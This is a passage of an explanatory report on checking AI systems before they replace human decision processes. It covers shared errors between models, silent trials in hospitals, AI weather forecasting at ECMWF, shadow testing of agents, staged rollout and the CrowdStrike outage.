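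Suppose 2% of benefit claims are hard, and each system gets 30% of the hard claims and 0.5% of the others wrong. Each is then wrong on 1.09% of all claims. If their errors were independent, the systems would share about 12 errors in 100,000 claims. Instead they would share about 182, nearly all on hard claims. The covariance can also be negative if the claims that are hard for one system are easy for the other, in which case the systems will share fewer errors than if their errors were independent.

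*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 initial tests. On a million new inputs, 27 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

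Most of the trouble came from one geometry mistake. The specification called for the smallest circle that could contain three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in programs from several companies' tools and in all three programming languages. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. If an institution had used one program of such a pair as its old system and the other as its new one, it would probably have seen them agree on all million inputs, including the ones both got wrong.

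Ron and colleagues also took majority votes among three of the programs, which lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million and the highest from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed isolated mistakes but not those that two of the three programs shared. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that voting is useful, although it comes from a single specification and more than half the programs had no failures before voting.

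A broader test gave less encouraging results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models wrote programs for 224 problems. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This suggests that agreement may be least informative on unusual claims, where an agency most needs a second opinion.

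Voting among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, so asking the same model again in different words is a poor way to check its answer.

Comparing two systems doesn't reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer. Multiple-choice questions make it possible to measure how often this happens. Kim and colleagues examined 349 models on about 12,000 questions and another set of 71 models on about 14,000. When two models in the larger group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the smaller group, the figures were 60% and 33%.

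The problem may be worse in law, which is closer to the agency's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but nobody could tell which model that was without an answer key.

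It is unclear whether better models will share fewer errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies measured different things. The first looked at identical wrong answers, and the second looked at programs failing the same tests. Faulty answer keys might also explain part of Kim and colleagues' result. If a question's official answer is wrong, two good models that give the right answer will count as sharing an error.

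These experiments compare AI systems with one another, but an agency replacing caseworkers needs to know how often an AI system and a caseworker make the same mistake. They could do so less often than two AI systems, because different things are hard for tired people and language models, or more often, because both may follow the same misleading manual. The agency will have to measure this by auditing claims on which the AI system and the caseworker agree.

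### Whether an AI system inherits the old system's faults

An AI system trained on past decisions can learn the old process's errors, because its training rewards it for reproducing each recorded decision, right or wrong. It probably won't learn all of them. If caseworkers occasionally overlook a document, most similar claims in the records still have the right decision, and the system is likely to learn that. But if caseworkers always treat a one-off severance payment as monthly income, every such claim in the records has the same error, so the system has no correct examples to learn from.

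This would make a comparison misleadingly favourable. The AI system would disagree with caseworkers mostly where they had been careless, and it would usually be right, but it would agree with them where they had consistently misapplied a rule. In the 100,000 claims, the 850 errors that only the old process made could all be careless ones, and the 494 shared errors could all involve severance payments. The reviewers would see a system that corrects caseworkers' mistakes, but it would still refuse the same people caseworkers had wrongly refused for years.

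A general-purpose language model that was never given the agency's decisions avoids this problem. But it would still work from the agency's manual, and a shared document can cause shared errors by itself. In the repeat of the missile experiment, Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a specification that was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

The agency can test for inherited faults if it knows of some. Appeals and court rulings may have identified rules that caseworkers used to misapply. The agency can run claims that involve those rules through the AI system and see whether it repeats the old mistakes. If it does, the system has probably also learned mistakes that nobody has discovered. Correcting the training records would remove only the known mistakes.

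Caseworkers can also adopt the AI system's errors. Once they see its suggestions, automation bias may raise agreement even if nobody has become more accurate. Agreement is therefore better evidence of accuracy during a shadow run, when caseworkers don't see the suggestions, than it is later.

### Keeping the old system as a permanent check

Some institutions may want to keep a simple old system running after the switch to stop some of the new system's errors. Littlewood and Rushby show how engineers can, in certain cases, calculate how much protection this gives. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

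Instead of multiplying the two failure rates, Littlewood and Rushby use the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault that could make it fail on at least one demand. Their argument has three steps:

1. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails on a demand and the simple one is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.
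3. Whether the simple system contains a fault is the same for every demand. Learning that the complex system failed on a particular demand, perhaps because it was a hard one, therefore says nothing about whether the simple system is perfect.

If the complex system fails on a demand with probability a and the simple one is imperfect with probability b, the pair fails with probability at most a × b.

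In practice, assessors don't know a or b, and a single doubt can affect both estimates. For example, the designers of both systems may have misunderstood what counts as an emergency. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C that some common fault defeats both systems, which makes the bound

C + (1 − C) × a × b

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, a is 1 in 1,000 and b is 1 in 100. The pair then fails on at most about 2 demands in 100,000, and half of that bound comes from C. If engineers improved both a and b to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the bound would only halve, to about 1 in 100,000.

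Most old systems can't be treated as possibly perfect, because a single known fault rules that out. The agency's old process is wrong on 1.4% of claims, so b equals 1 and the bound is no better than the AI system's own failure rate. The old process might still catch many of the AI system's errors, but this argument can't show how many. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" system, which may contain a fault but fails so rarely that the fault hardly matters, and an error rate of 1.4% is too high for that extension to apply.

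A small piece of the old rules might qualify. The agency could keep a check that sends a claim to a caseworker whenever the AI system would refuse someone whose verified income is below the limit and who meets a short list of other conditions. Suppose the AI system would wrongly refuse 1% of these people, and the agency sees a 5% chance that the check is faulty and a 0.1% chance that its own reading of the law behind both systems is wrong. If the caseworkers decide correctly, the bound on wrongful refusals in this group is then about 0.15%. This is an average over the agency's doubts, since a sound check will stop all the wrongful refusals it covers and a faulty one may stop none.

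The check will also stop some correct refusals, and each one takes up a caseworker's time. Littlewood and Rushby include such false alarms in their calculation of risk because either system can trigger a shutdown alone. Letting the main system overrule the check would reduce false alarms but can also remove the protection.

In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. One of the two main fuel computers controlled the pumps, but a fault kept its commands from reaching them. A separate device monitored fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that warning unless both main computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended that the separate device always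 be able to trigger the warning.

The agency's check should be able to stop a refusal however high the AI system's confidence is. The agency must update the check whenever the law changes, then confirm again that it has no faults. It can do this for a page of income rules, but probably not for the whole old system.

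## What shadow running has found in hospitals and weather services

An agency that compares its AI system with the old process has to pay reviewers to settle each disagreement. Hospitals can often check a prediction against what later happens to the patient instead, and weather services can check a forecast against the actual weather within days. Both have published results from running AI systems on live cases.

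### How a hospital runs a silent trial

*The silent trial* (2022) describes how Kwong, Erdman and colleagues ran their model in shadow mode at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. The model assesses infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine drains poorly. Most cases clear up without treatment, but some children need surgery. To find out which, doctors typically repeat an ultrasound every three to six months for several years. They may also order a renogram, a scan that uses a radioactive tracer and can require a needle in a vein and a catheter. The model uses two ultrasound images to estimate the probability that a kidney has an obstruction that needs surgery.

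A silent trial of such a model has five steps:

1. The model receives data on real patients as they arrive. In Toronto, these were ultrasound images from clinic visits between August and December 2020.
2. Researchers record its predictions and hide them from the clinicians, who treat patients as usual.
3. The researchers wait for outcomes. In Toronto, they later collected each patient's details and the surgeons' decision on whether to operate.
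4. They compare predictions with outcomes, both overall and for groups such as girls or patients scanned on a particular machine. They use a threshold, the score above which the model flags a kidney, that they chose beforehand. Kwong and colleagues set theirs to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because missing one would be especially harmful.
5. The hospital decides whether to repair the model and repeat the trial, let clinicians see the predictions in a further trial, or give up.

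Researchers may have to hide information from each other too. *Development and evaluation of multimodal AI for diagnosis and triage*, the protocol for an AI system that diagnoses eye diseases, keeps the AI's output from the assessors who establish the correct diagnosis, since it might sway them. It also keeps the correct diagnosis from the researchers who enter patient data into the system, since they might enter it in a way that hints at the answer.

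### A kidney model that flagged every scan

Kwong and colleagues report the model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random obstructed kidney higher than a random unobstructed one (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the past scans, but 0.50 on 523 scans from live clinic visits. The model flagged every live scan, so it caught all 136 obstructed kidneys but raised a false alarm on all 387 others. The confidence interval around 0.50 had no width, which suggests that the model gave nearly every scan the same score.

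The researchers suspected three causes. The live patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The images also looked different, even after the researchers cropped and adjusted them the same way as the old ones.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it does not flag.

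| Model and test data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, past scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original model, first silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With the child's age and the kidney's side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| With the image format corrected as well | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained model, second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

Giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney made almost no difference. The researchers then noticed that the past images were JPEG files, a format that discards some detail to save space, while the live ones were PNG files, which keep it. When they converted the live images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85. It reached 0.84 even without the age and side, so the file format explains nearly all of the recovery.

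Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) comment in *AI as an intervention* that reviewing differences in the populations before the silent trial could have saved time and resources. Comparing only the patients would have pointed to age and side, which hardly mattered, so the review would also have had to compare the files.

The score of 0.85 is weak evidence that the repaired model works, because the researchers had used the same scans to find the fault. They therefore retrained the model on all the data collected so far and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans, where the AUC was 0.91.

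That is as good as the original test score, but the model still raised many false alarms, flagging about 290 of the 636 unobstructed kidneys. It was more sensitive than the researchers intended, catching 97% of obstructed kidneys instead of 90%. Only about one in five flagged scans showed a kidney that surgeons later operated on. The model is more useful for identifying low-risk children, whom a clinic could then spare an invasive test. Of the roughly 345 scans it didn't flag, only about two showed an obstructed kidney.

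Kwong and colleagues also report a sensitivity above 90% in every group they checked, which they take as support for the model's safety, but some of the groups were very small. The second trial included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. The model caught all six, but with so few scans, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for girls is 39%.

Progress since then has been slow. In *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis*, Khondker, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested related models on patients from Toronto, Stanford and Philadelphia, and found that using images from several visits was no better than using one. They warn against extending their findings beyond their own hospital.

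A clinical trial of the model is now on a public register. Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists a target of 322 children under two and a planned start in August 2026. One clinician will write a care plan without the model, then see its prediction and decide whether to change the plan. A separate expert, who doesn't know whether the plan changed, will make the final decision. The main result will be the share of plans that clinicians revise. Six years after the first silent trial began, the researchers are not yet preparing to measure whether children do better when clinicians use the model.

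### A smaller drop in London

A moderate drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than an obvious failure, such as a model that flags every patient. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay longer than three days. The model was right for 88% of past admissions in testing, but for only 77.6% of the 1,052 admissions in a silent run from January to June 2024.

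The error rate nearly doubled, from 12% in the tests to 22% in live use, although Rigny and colleagues describe the two results as consistent. The model made about 110 more wrong predictions than it would have at the test error rate. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from a different mix of patients. Short stays are harder to predict, and the published figures imply that they made up nearly 40% of live admissions, compared with perhaps 25–30% in the tests. That change alone would have lowered accuracy only from 88% to about 86%. Most of the drop came from the model getting worse at recognising both short stays (from 79% to 70%) and long ones (from 91% to 82%).

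The model may still be useful, since predicting a long stay for everyone would have been right only about 62% of the time. It is less clear whether the model does better than the hospital's staff. Rigny and colleagues found that a model beat a panel of six clinicians in overall accuracy, but they used 50 test patients and a different model, which reads the records as text. To repeat the comparison under live conditions, the hospital would have to ask clinicians for their predictions at admission.

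An advantage of length of stay as an outcome is that the hospital records it for every patient and nobody has to judge what the right answer was.

### What 75 silent trials measured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for work published between 2015 and 2025. It found 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria for a silent trial. Nearly all of the 75 reported the AUC or similar measures of technical performance. Far fewer reported checking the AI's outputs against a clinical ground truth at the site where the system was running, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness.

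This is a serious gap, because researchers can calculate an AUC from any recorded label, such as a diagnosis code entered for billing, without confirming that the patient had the disease. The records can also be wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models extracted quality measures from patient records and were right in nearly half of the cases where they disagreed with human staff.

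The review appeared in the journal *Nature Health*. Its corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials focused on measures with no clinical use, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist for silent trials. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presents a project called CANAIRI that is working on some. McCradden, who also worked on the Toronto trial and the review, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

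The 75 published trials may give too favourable a picture of how AI models perform on live patients. A hospital that drops a model after a poor silent trial has little reason to publish the result, and Kwong and colleagues might not have published their AUC of 0.50 if they had failed to repair the model.

There is even less evidence from later stages. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 eligible studies evaluating clinical AI after development, and some of those were silent trials or laboratory work. The direct evidence from live use came mostly from rich countries and disproportionately from radiology.

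### When clinicians learn to predict the hidden model

A model can affect care even when its predictions are hidden. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner, leads the hydronephrosis clinic at SickKids and oversees the kidney model. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, she began to anticipate how the model would classify an ultrasound while the model was still in a silent trial. Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis whom she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%.

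The paper *When the Model Trains You* (reported in Medical Xpress, 2024) calls this effect induced belief revision. Clinicians can pick up a model's habits by repeatedly seeing its inputs and outputs. Even before any model exists, they can also develop an intuition from collecting and labelling the data.

SickKids attributes the change directly to Rickard's exposure to the model. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one clinician's referrals over time, because she also gained three years of experience and later patients may have had milder cases. The referral rate also can't show whether any of the scans she didn't order would have found an obstruction.

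Even if the model caused only part of the change, that part would distort a silent trial. The trial is supposed to compare the model with normal care, but clinicians would already be using some of what they had learned from the model, so it would seem to offer less improvement than it really did. The model could also influence the outcome it was scored against. Kwong and colleagues scored it against surgeons' decisions about whether to operate, which invasive scans help inform.

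The SickKids team suggests limiting clinicians' exposure to the model, especially where one person provides most of the care. In the benefits agency, the people who label training data or review disagreements should not also decide claims during the shadow run. A small office may have nobody else qualified to label the data or review the disagreements.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A silent trial can score a prediction only if someone learns the outcome, which often depends on what the old process decided. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. For example, a bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. If a new system would have lent to people the old one rejected, the trial can't show whether those decisions were right, however long it runs.

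Joshi and colleagues give the example of structural heart disease, which doctors diagnose with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, costs about a twentieth as much and is ten times as common. Human experts can't identify the disease from an ECG alone, but there is growing evidence that AI models can. A hospital would like to use such a model to find cases that doctors miss, but it can check the model's answers only for patients who also had an echocardiogram, and doctors already suspected those patients of having the disease.

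Suppose the model flags 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. The share of flagged patients who have the disease depends heavily on how common it is among the people the hospital tests.

| Per 1,000 patients | Patients who had an echocardiogram | All patients with an ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 300 | 30 |
| Ill and flagged | 240 | 24 |
| Healthy but flagged | 70 | 97 |
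| Flagged patients who are ill | 77% | 20% |

In a silent trial that scored only patients with an echocardiogram, three-quarters of the model's alarms would be right. If the hospital then used the model on everyone with an ECG, only one in five would be right. The real difference could be larger, because the model may also be less accurate on patients with milder or unusual symptoms.

Researchers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones, but that doesn't help with kinds of patients whom doctors never test. A more reliable method is to test a random sample of the untested patients. This can be expensive, since at these rates 300 extra echocardiograms would find about nine people with the disease.

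For the kidney model, every child has a recorded outcome, but that outcome is a surgeon's decision. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons operated on it. If surgeons wrongly decided against an operation, a correct prediction of obstruction would count as a false alarm. Surgery rates also varied between hospitals in Khondker and colleagues' data, from 5% of patients at Stanford to 12% in Toronto and 67% in Philadelphia. Some of that difference probably reflects which patients were included, but the researchers also suspect that the hospitals operate for different reasons. The AUC of 0.91 therefore partly measures how well the model predicts when surgeons in Toronto choose to operate.

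If a benefits agency scored its AI system only on errors that came to light, selective labels would make a system that refused more people look more accurate. An audit or an employer's records may later expose a wrong approval, but a wrong refusal rarely comes to light without an appeal. To avoid this bias, the agency has to investigate a random sample of refused claims as thoroughly as it would a suspicious approval.

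### How people respond to the output

Shadow running also can't show how staff would respond to predictions they could see. Poursoltan and colleagues write that silent deployment can measure a model's accuracy at a particular hospital and estimate how many alerts it would send, but can't determine whether patients would do better once staff act on those alerts. In the second Toronto trial, the model flagged about half of all scans. Clinicians might respond by checking each flagged scan carefully or by ignoring the flags altogether.

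Rigny and colleagues got evidence about their system's usefulness only when they showed its output to staff. Besides predicting length of stay, the system finds past patients who resemble a new one. In a pilot with 25 intensive-care cases, clinicians rated these matches for usefulness, giving them an average of 4.2 out of 10 when the patient arrived and 4.4 two weeks later. That difference is much too small to mean anything in 25 cases, and both scores are low for a tool meant to support decisions.

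Asking people about a tool in advance is a poor substitute for seeing how they respond to it in use. Kwong and colleagues surveyed families at the kidney clinic who had not yet seen the tool in use. Of the 44 who answered, 68% supported using AI in their child's care, and some of the others feared that it would replace contact with the doctor.

Accuracy becomes harder to measure once people act on a model's warnings. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without help. If nurses respond and prevent half of those cases, only 20 patients deteriorate, so the share of correct warnings appears to drop from 40% to 20% even though the system is working well. A silent trial avoids this problem because nobody acts on the warnings. An institution should keep the trial's results as a baseline, since it may never again be able to measure accuracy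 without the effects of people's responses.

### Weather forecasts, where the truth arrives within days

Weather services can check every forecast a few days later, so they have no selective labels. Forecasting a storm doesn't prevent it, so they can also publish a new model's output without distorting the measurement of its accuracy.

The established model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), calculates future weather from the laws of physics. Its newer Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) learned to predict the weather from past data. ECMWF (2025) made the AI model operational on 25 February 2025, alongside the physical one. It reported that the AI model beat leading physical models by up to 20% on many measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, while using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

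In July 2025, ECMWF made an AI ensemble operational. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. ECMWF had first produced AI ensemble forecasts in June 2024, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026), so it already had about a year of experience with them.

Because users can see both forecasts, this is parallel running but not shadow deployment. ECMWF publishes scorecards comparing the current versions of the two systems and lists the known problems with each, so a forecaster can look up which system to trust for a particular purpose.

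The comparison has exposed a weakness in the AI model. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* explains that AI models are better than the IFS at predicting a cyclone's path but worse at predicting its strength. ECMWF attributes the poorer strength forecasts partly to the rarity of extreme storms in the training data and to the models' limited resolution. Another cause is that developers train the models to minimise squared error, which favours smooth forecasts.

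Suppose a cyclone is equally likely to bring winds of 20 or 60 metres per second to a town, depending on its path. A forecast of 60 is right half the time and 40 too high the other half, so its average squared error is (0 + 1,600)/2 = 800. A forecast of 40 is always wrong by 20, so its squared error is 400. Training therefore rewards the model for predicting 40, a wind speed that will not occur. This lowers its average error but understates the danger if the stronger winds hit.

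The same weakness appears in models from other organisations, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The physical model and the measured winds make this shared error visible, but comparing AI models only with one another could easily have hidden it.

ECMWF has since developed a correction that adjusts the AI model's cyclone forecasts without replacing the model, as ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes. Developers trained it on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 and gave extra weight to storms that strengthened rapidly. It reduced the AI model's intensity error on cyclones from 2025. As with the kidney model, performance on new cases will be a stronger test.

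Even when answers come quickly and reliably, evidence about rare events accumulates slowly, so ECMWF also studies violent storms individually. Its *Severe storms in the age of machine learning* compares the physical and AI forecasts for Storm Amy, which brought damaging winds to northwestern Europe in October 2025.

ECMWF describes the AI model as an addition to its physical models, and the results so far support keeping both. A service that switched off the physical model because the AI model scored better on average would have lost the physical model's better forecasts of cyclone strength. A benefits agency might similarly find that an AI system is better on most claims but worse on a rare kind where mistakes do the most harm. The agency would probably take longer to notice, because it has to pay to find out the right answer for each claim.

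### Why agents that act are harder to shadow

The kidney model and the weather model each only produce an answer, while an AI agent that handles a benefit claim might request wage records, write to the claimant, update the file and issue a payment. Hospitals are also interested in AI agents. Poursoltan and colleagues mention a programme in Utah that allows AI models to refill prescriptions.

A hidden agent can read real records, but it must not change them, or claimants would receive two letters and perhaps two payments. Engineers can block its actions, but then the agent receives error messages it wouldn't see in normal use, and it may keep retrying or give up. They can instead give the agent a private copy of the database and a dummy mail service that confirms each letter as sent. If they refresh the copy from the real records every night, they erase the agent's changes, but if they don't,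 the copy goes out of date.

The harder problem is that a simulated letter gets no reply. Suppose a woman claims unemployment benefit after leaving her job because of back pain. The caseworker asks whether she had requested lighter work, while the hidden agent would have asked for a doctor's note. She answers only the caseworker, so the real file now contains her answer about lighter work but no reply to the agent's request, and it no longer matches the case history the agent would have produced.

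This happens quickly in long tasks. If the agent and the caseworker choose the same action 95% of the time, independently at each step, their histories match in 60% of claims after 10 steps and in 36% after 20. Once the histories differ, the final decisions are hard to compare. If the agent refuses the woman's claim, the reason may be only that the doctor's note never came. If it approves the claim after reading her answer to the caseworker, the approval is partly due to the caseworker's question.

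Engineers could return the agent to the real file before every step and record only what it would do next. This makes each step comparable, but the agent always works from a file a caseworker has kept in order. If it misreads a weekly wage as a monthly one at the third step, the next reset removes the mistake. In real use, the agent would carry the wrong figure through the rest of the claim. The test therefore measures errors per step, while the agency needs to know how many claims end in a wrong decision.

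Another option is to have a second program play the claimant, so that the agent can finish the task in its own way. The result then depends on how realistic the simulated claimant is. A language model in this role may give clear and complete answers, while real claimants misunderstand questions, send the wrong document or don't reply for three weeks.

Shadow running can still find faults in agents, as it did in the experiment with embodied agents in *Governed Capability Evolution*. Beyond that, it can show less the more a task depends on other people's reactions. A prescription refill is close to a single decision, so a hospital could log which refills the agent would approve and compare them with the clinicians' decisions. A phone call with a patient is much harder to shadow, because what the patient says depends on what the caller asks.

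For conversations of this kind, Poursoltan and colleagues recommend studying recordings and transcripts from real use, especially to see whether the system handed the right cases to a person. They suggest that institutions set the rules for these handovers before full automation, possibly during a period when the AI acts and staff review its actions soon afterwards. Staff can then correct a mistake only if the action is reversible. A benefits agency could start by letting the agent request missing documents, since an unnecessary request takes some of the claimant's time but doesn't stop a payment.

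## Staged rollout and randomised introduction

A silent trial can't measure how claimants respond to the AI system, because they respond only once it decides real claims and sends real letters. Some then misunderstand its questions, some phone the office and some appeal. A silent trial also can't measure how the system's decisions affect people afterwards, such as whether they keep up with the rent.

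The system's decisions also change the claims that arrive later. If advisers notice that the system approves more claims that mention a doctor's note, they will tell their clients to mention one. People it refuses may apply again. If it takes over the simple claims, caseworkers are left with the hard ones, and their error rate will rise even if they work as well as before. These effects can take months to build up, so a stage of one or two weeks will probably be too short to show them.

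### How the stages work

The agency first needs a rule for which claims the new system decides. Software can convert each claimant's reference number into a random-looking number from 0 to 99. Sending everyone with the number 0 to the new system makes a 1% stage, and adding the numbers 1 to 9 makes a 10% stage. Because a claimant's number never changes, they stay with the same system when they send in another document, whereas drawing lots each time could switch them.

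Staff then monitor the system for problems. Crashes, slow responses and payments that banks reject show up within minutes. Signs of wrong decisions, such as an unusual number of refusals or appeals, take much longer to appear. The best comparison is with claims that caseworkers decided in the same week, since a factory closure or a holiday affects both groups of claims.

When a rollout stage is small, chance can hide a change in the decisions. If caseworkers refuse 30% of claims, an equally strict system that decides 200 claims a week will refuse between 47 and 73 in most weeks. If the refusal rate rose to 35%, the resulting 70 refusals could still be due to chance. With 2,000 claims a week, the normal range is about 560 to 640, and the same rise would produce 700 refusals, well outside it.

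A stopping rule sets out in advance which results will halt the rollout. A single payment of $100,000 might be enough to halt it. The agency needs a threshold for a measure such as the refusal rate, but checking the rate every week produces false alarms. If the rate crosses the threshold by chance in 5% of weeks, the agency has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks. It should use a stricter weekly threshold or a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

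An institution can halt a rollout without switching the system off. Inagaki explains that Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes prison software, returns a tool to the previous phase after a sustained rise in errors. This limits the harm while staff keep collecting evidence about the fault. It suits errors that people can correct, but a fault that stops payments altogether calls for a full rollback.

Rollback restores the old system, but it doesn't reverse what the new one has already done. A claimant may have spent an overpayment, and demanding it back can cause hardship. A hospital can't withdraw a dose that a patient has already taken. The agency can make some decisions reversible for a while by holding refusal letters for two days and unusually large payments for one day, but a hospital can't delay urgent treatment in the same way.

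The size of the stage matters most while an error goes unnoticed. If the system wrongly refuses every self-employed claimant and the agency takes two weeks to find out, about 12 people suffer at the 1% stage, compared with 1,200 after a full release.

### How long a rare fault stays hidden

A fault that affects one claim in 5,000 would harm four people a week if the system decided all 20,000 claims. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the agency needs n claims, where

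1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ = 0.95, which gives n ≈ 15,000

This is the rule of three in reverse. The time it takes depends on the stage.

| Claims affected | Claims needed | 1% stage | 10% stage | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | about 150 | 4 working days | 3 hours | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 500 | about 1,500 | 7.5 weeks | 4 working days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 5,000 | about 15,000 | 75 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 4 working days |
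| 1 in 50,000 | about 150,000 | 14 years | 75 weeks | 7.5 weeks |

A 1% stage exposes frequent faults within days but is unlikely to expose rare ones. After four weeks, the agency has only a 15% chance of having seen the fault that affects one claim in 5,000. Another four weeks at 10% would raise this to 83%. It therefore makes sense to keep the first stage short, spend more time at 10%, and expect some faults to appear only after full release.

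These times also assume that somebody recognises the fault the first time it occurs. If staff notice only one affected claim in five, the 10% stage would have to last about 37 weeks instead of 7.5.

The agency can find the fault sooner by choosing which claims to send to the new system. Suppose the fault affects only people who had two employers in the same month, and that they file 1% of all claims. The fault then affects one in 50 of their claims. If the agency sends all 200 of these claims a week to the new system, it has a 95% chance of seeing the fault within four working days. Sending a random 1% of all claims would expose the same number of people but take 75 weeks to give the same chance.

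Sampling one group of claimants works only if the agency guesses the right group. A sample of people with two employers would never expose a fault that affects students. Such a sample also can't show the overall error rate, and it puts all the risk on one group. The agency can reduce that risk by having caseworkers approve every decision in the chosen group, or by testing the system on invented claims first.

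### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a fault that even a tiny first stage would have exposed. Its Falcon sensor runs deep inside Windows on customers' computers, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensors small files with new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how one of these files caused the crash:

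1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20.
2. In the tests and in the first rules of this type, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. The sensor therefore never tried to read the missing input.
3. A new rule on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checks such files assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, so it let the rule through.
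4. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but more than eight million devices had already crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the machines were stuck in reboot loops. Withdrawing the file didn't repair them, because a computer that keeps restarting can't reliably download a correction. CrowdStrike says about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

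Several earlier rules of the same type had worked well in customers' machines, but none of them used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about it. Similarly, a thousand correct decisions by an AI system at a benefits agency are no evidence of how it will handle a form that none of the claimants in those cases filed.

CrowdStrike concluded that it should release every such file in stages. Under its new process, a file that passes a first small test goes to successively larger groups of machines, called rings. After each step, engineers wait and examine data from the machines before widening the release or rolling it back. Customers also gained more control over when and where they install these files. If 1% of the affected machines had received the July file first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million.

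Security updates need to go out quickly because customers without the latest rules are easier to attack. But the crash came at the next relevant message from Windows, so even a short first stage could have revealed the fault. Staging alone would have limited the damage without removing the fault. CrowdStrike also corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it, and added tests that put a specific value in each field.

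CrowdStrike describes these files as configuration data, not code. The extensive tests for Windows certification apply to new versions of the sensor and are run with whatever files are current at the time. An agency could easily make a similar distinction between its AI system and the written instructions it gives the system. A new sentence in those instructions can change thousands of decisions, so it needs a staged release too.

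### An update to ChatGPT that users liked

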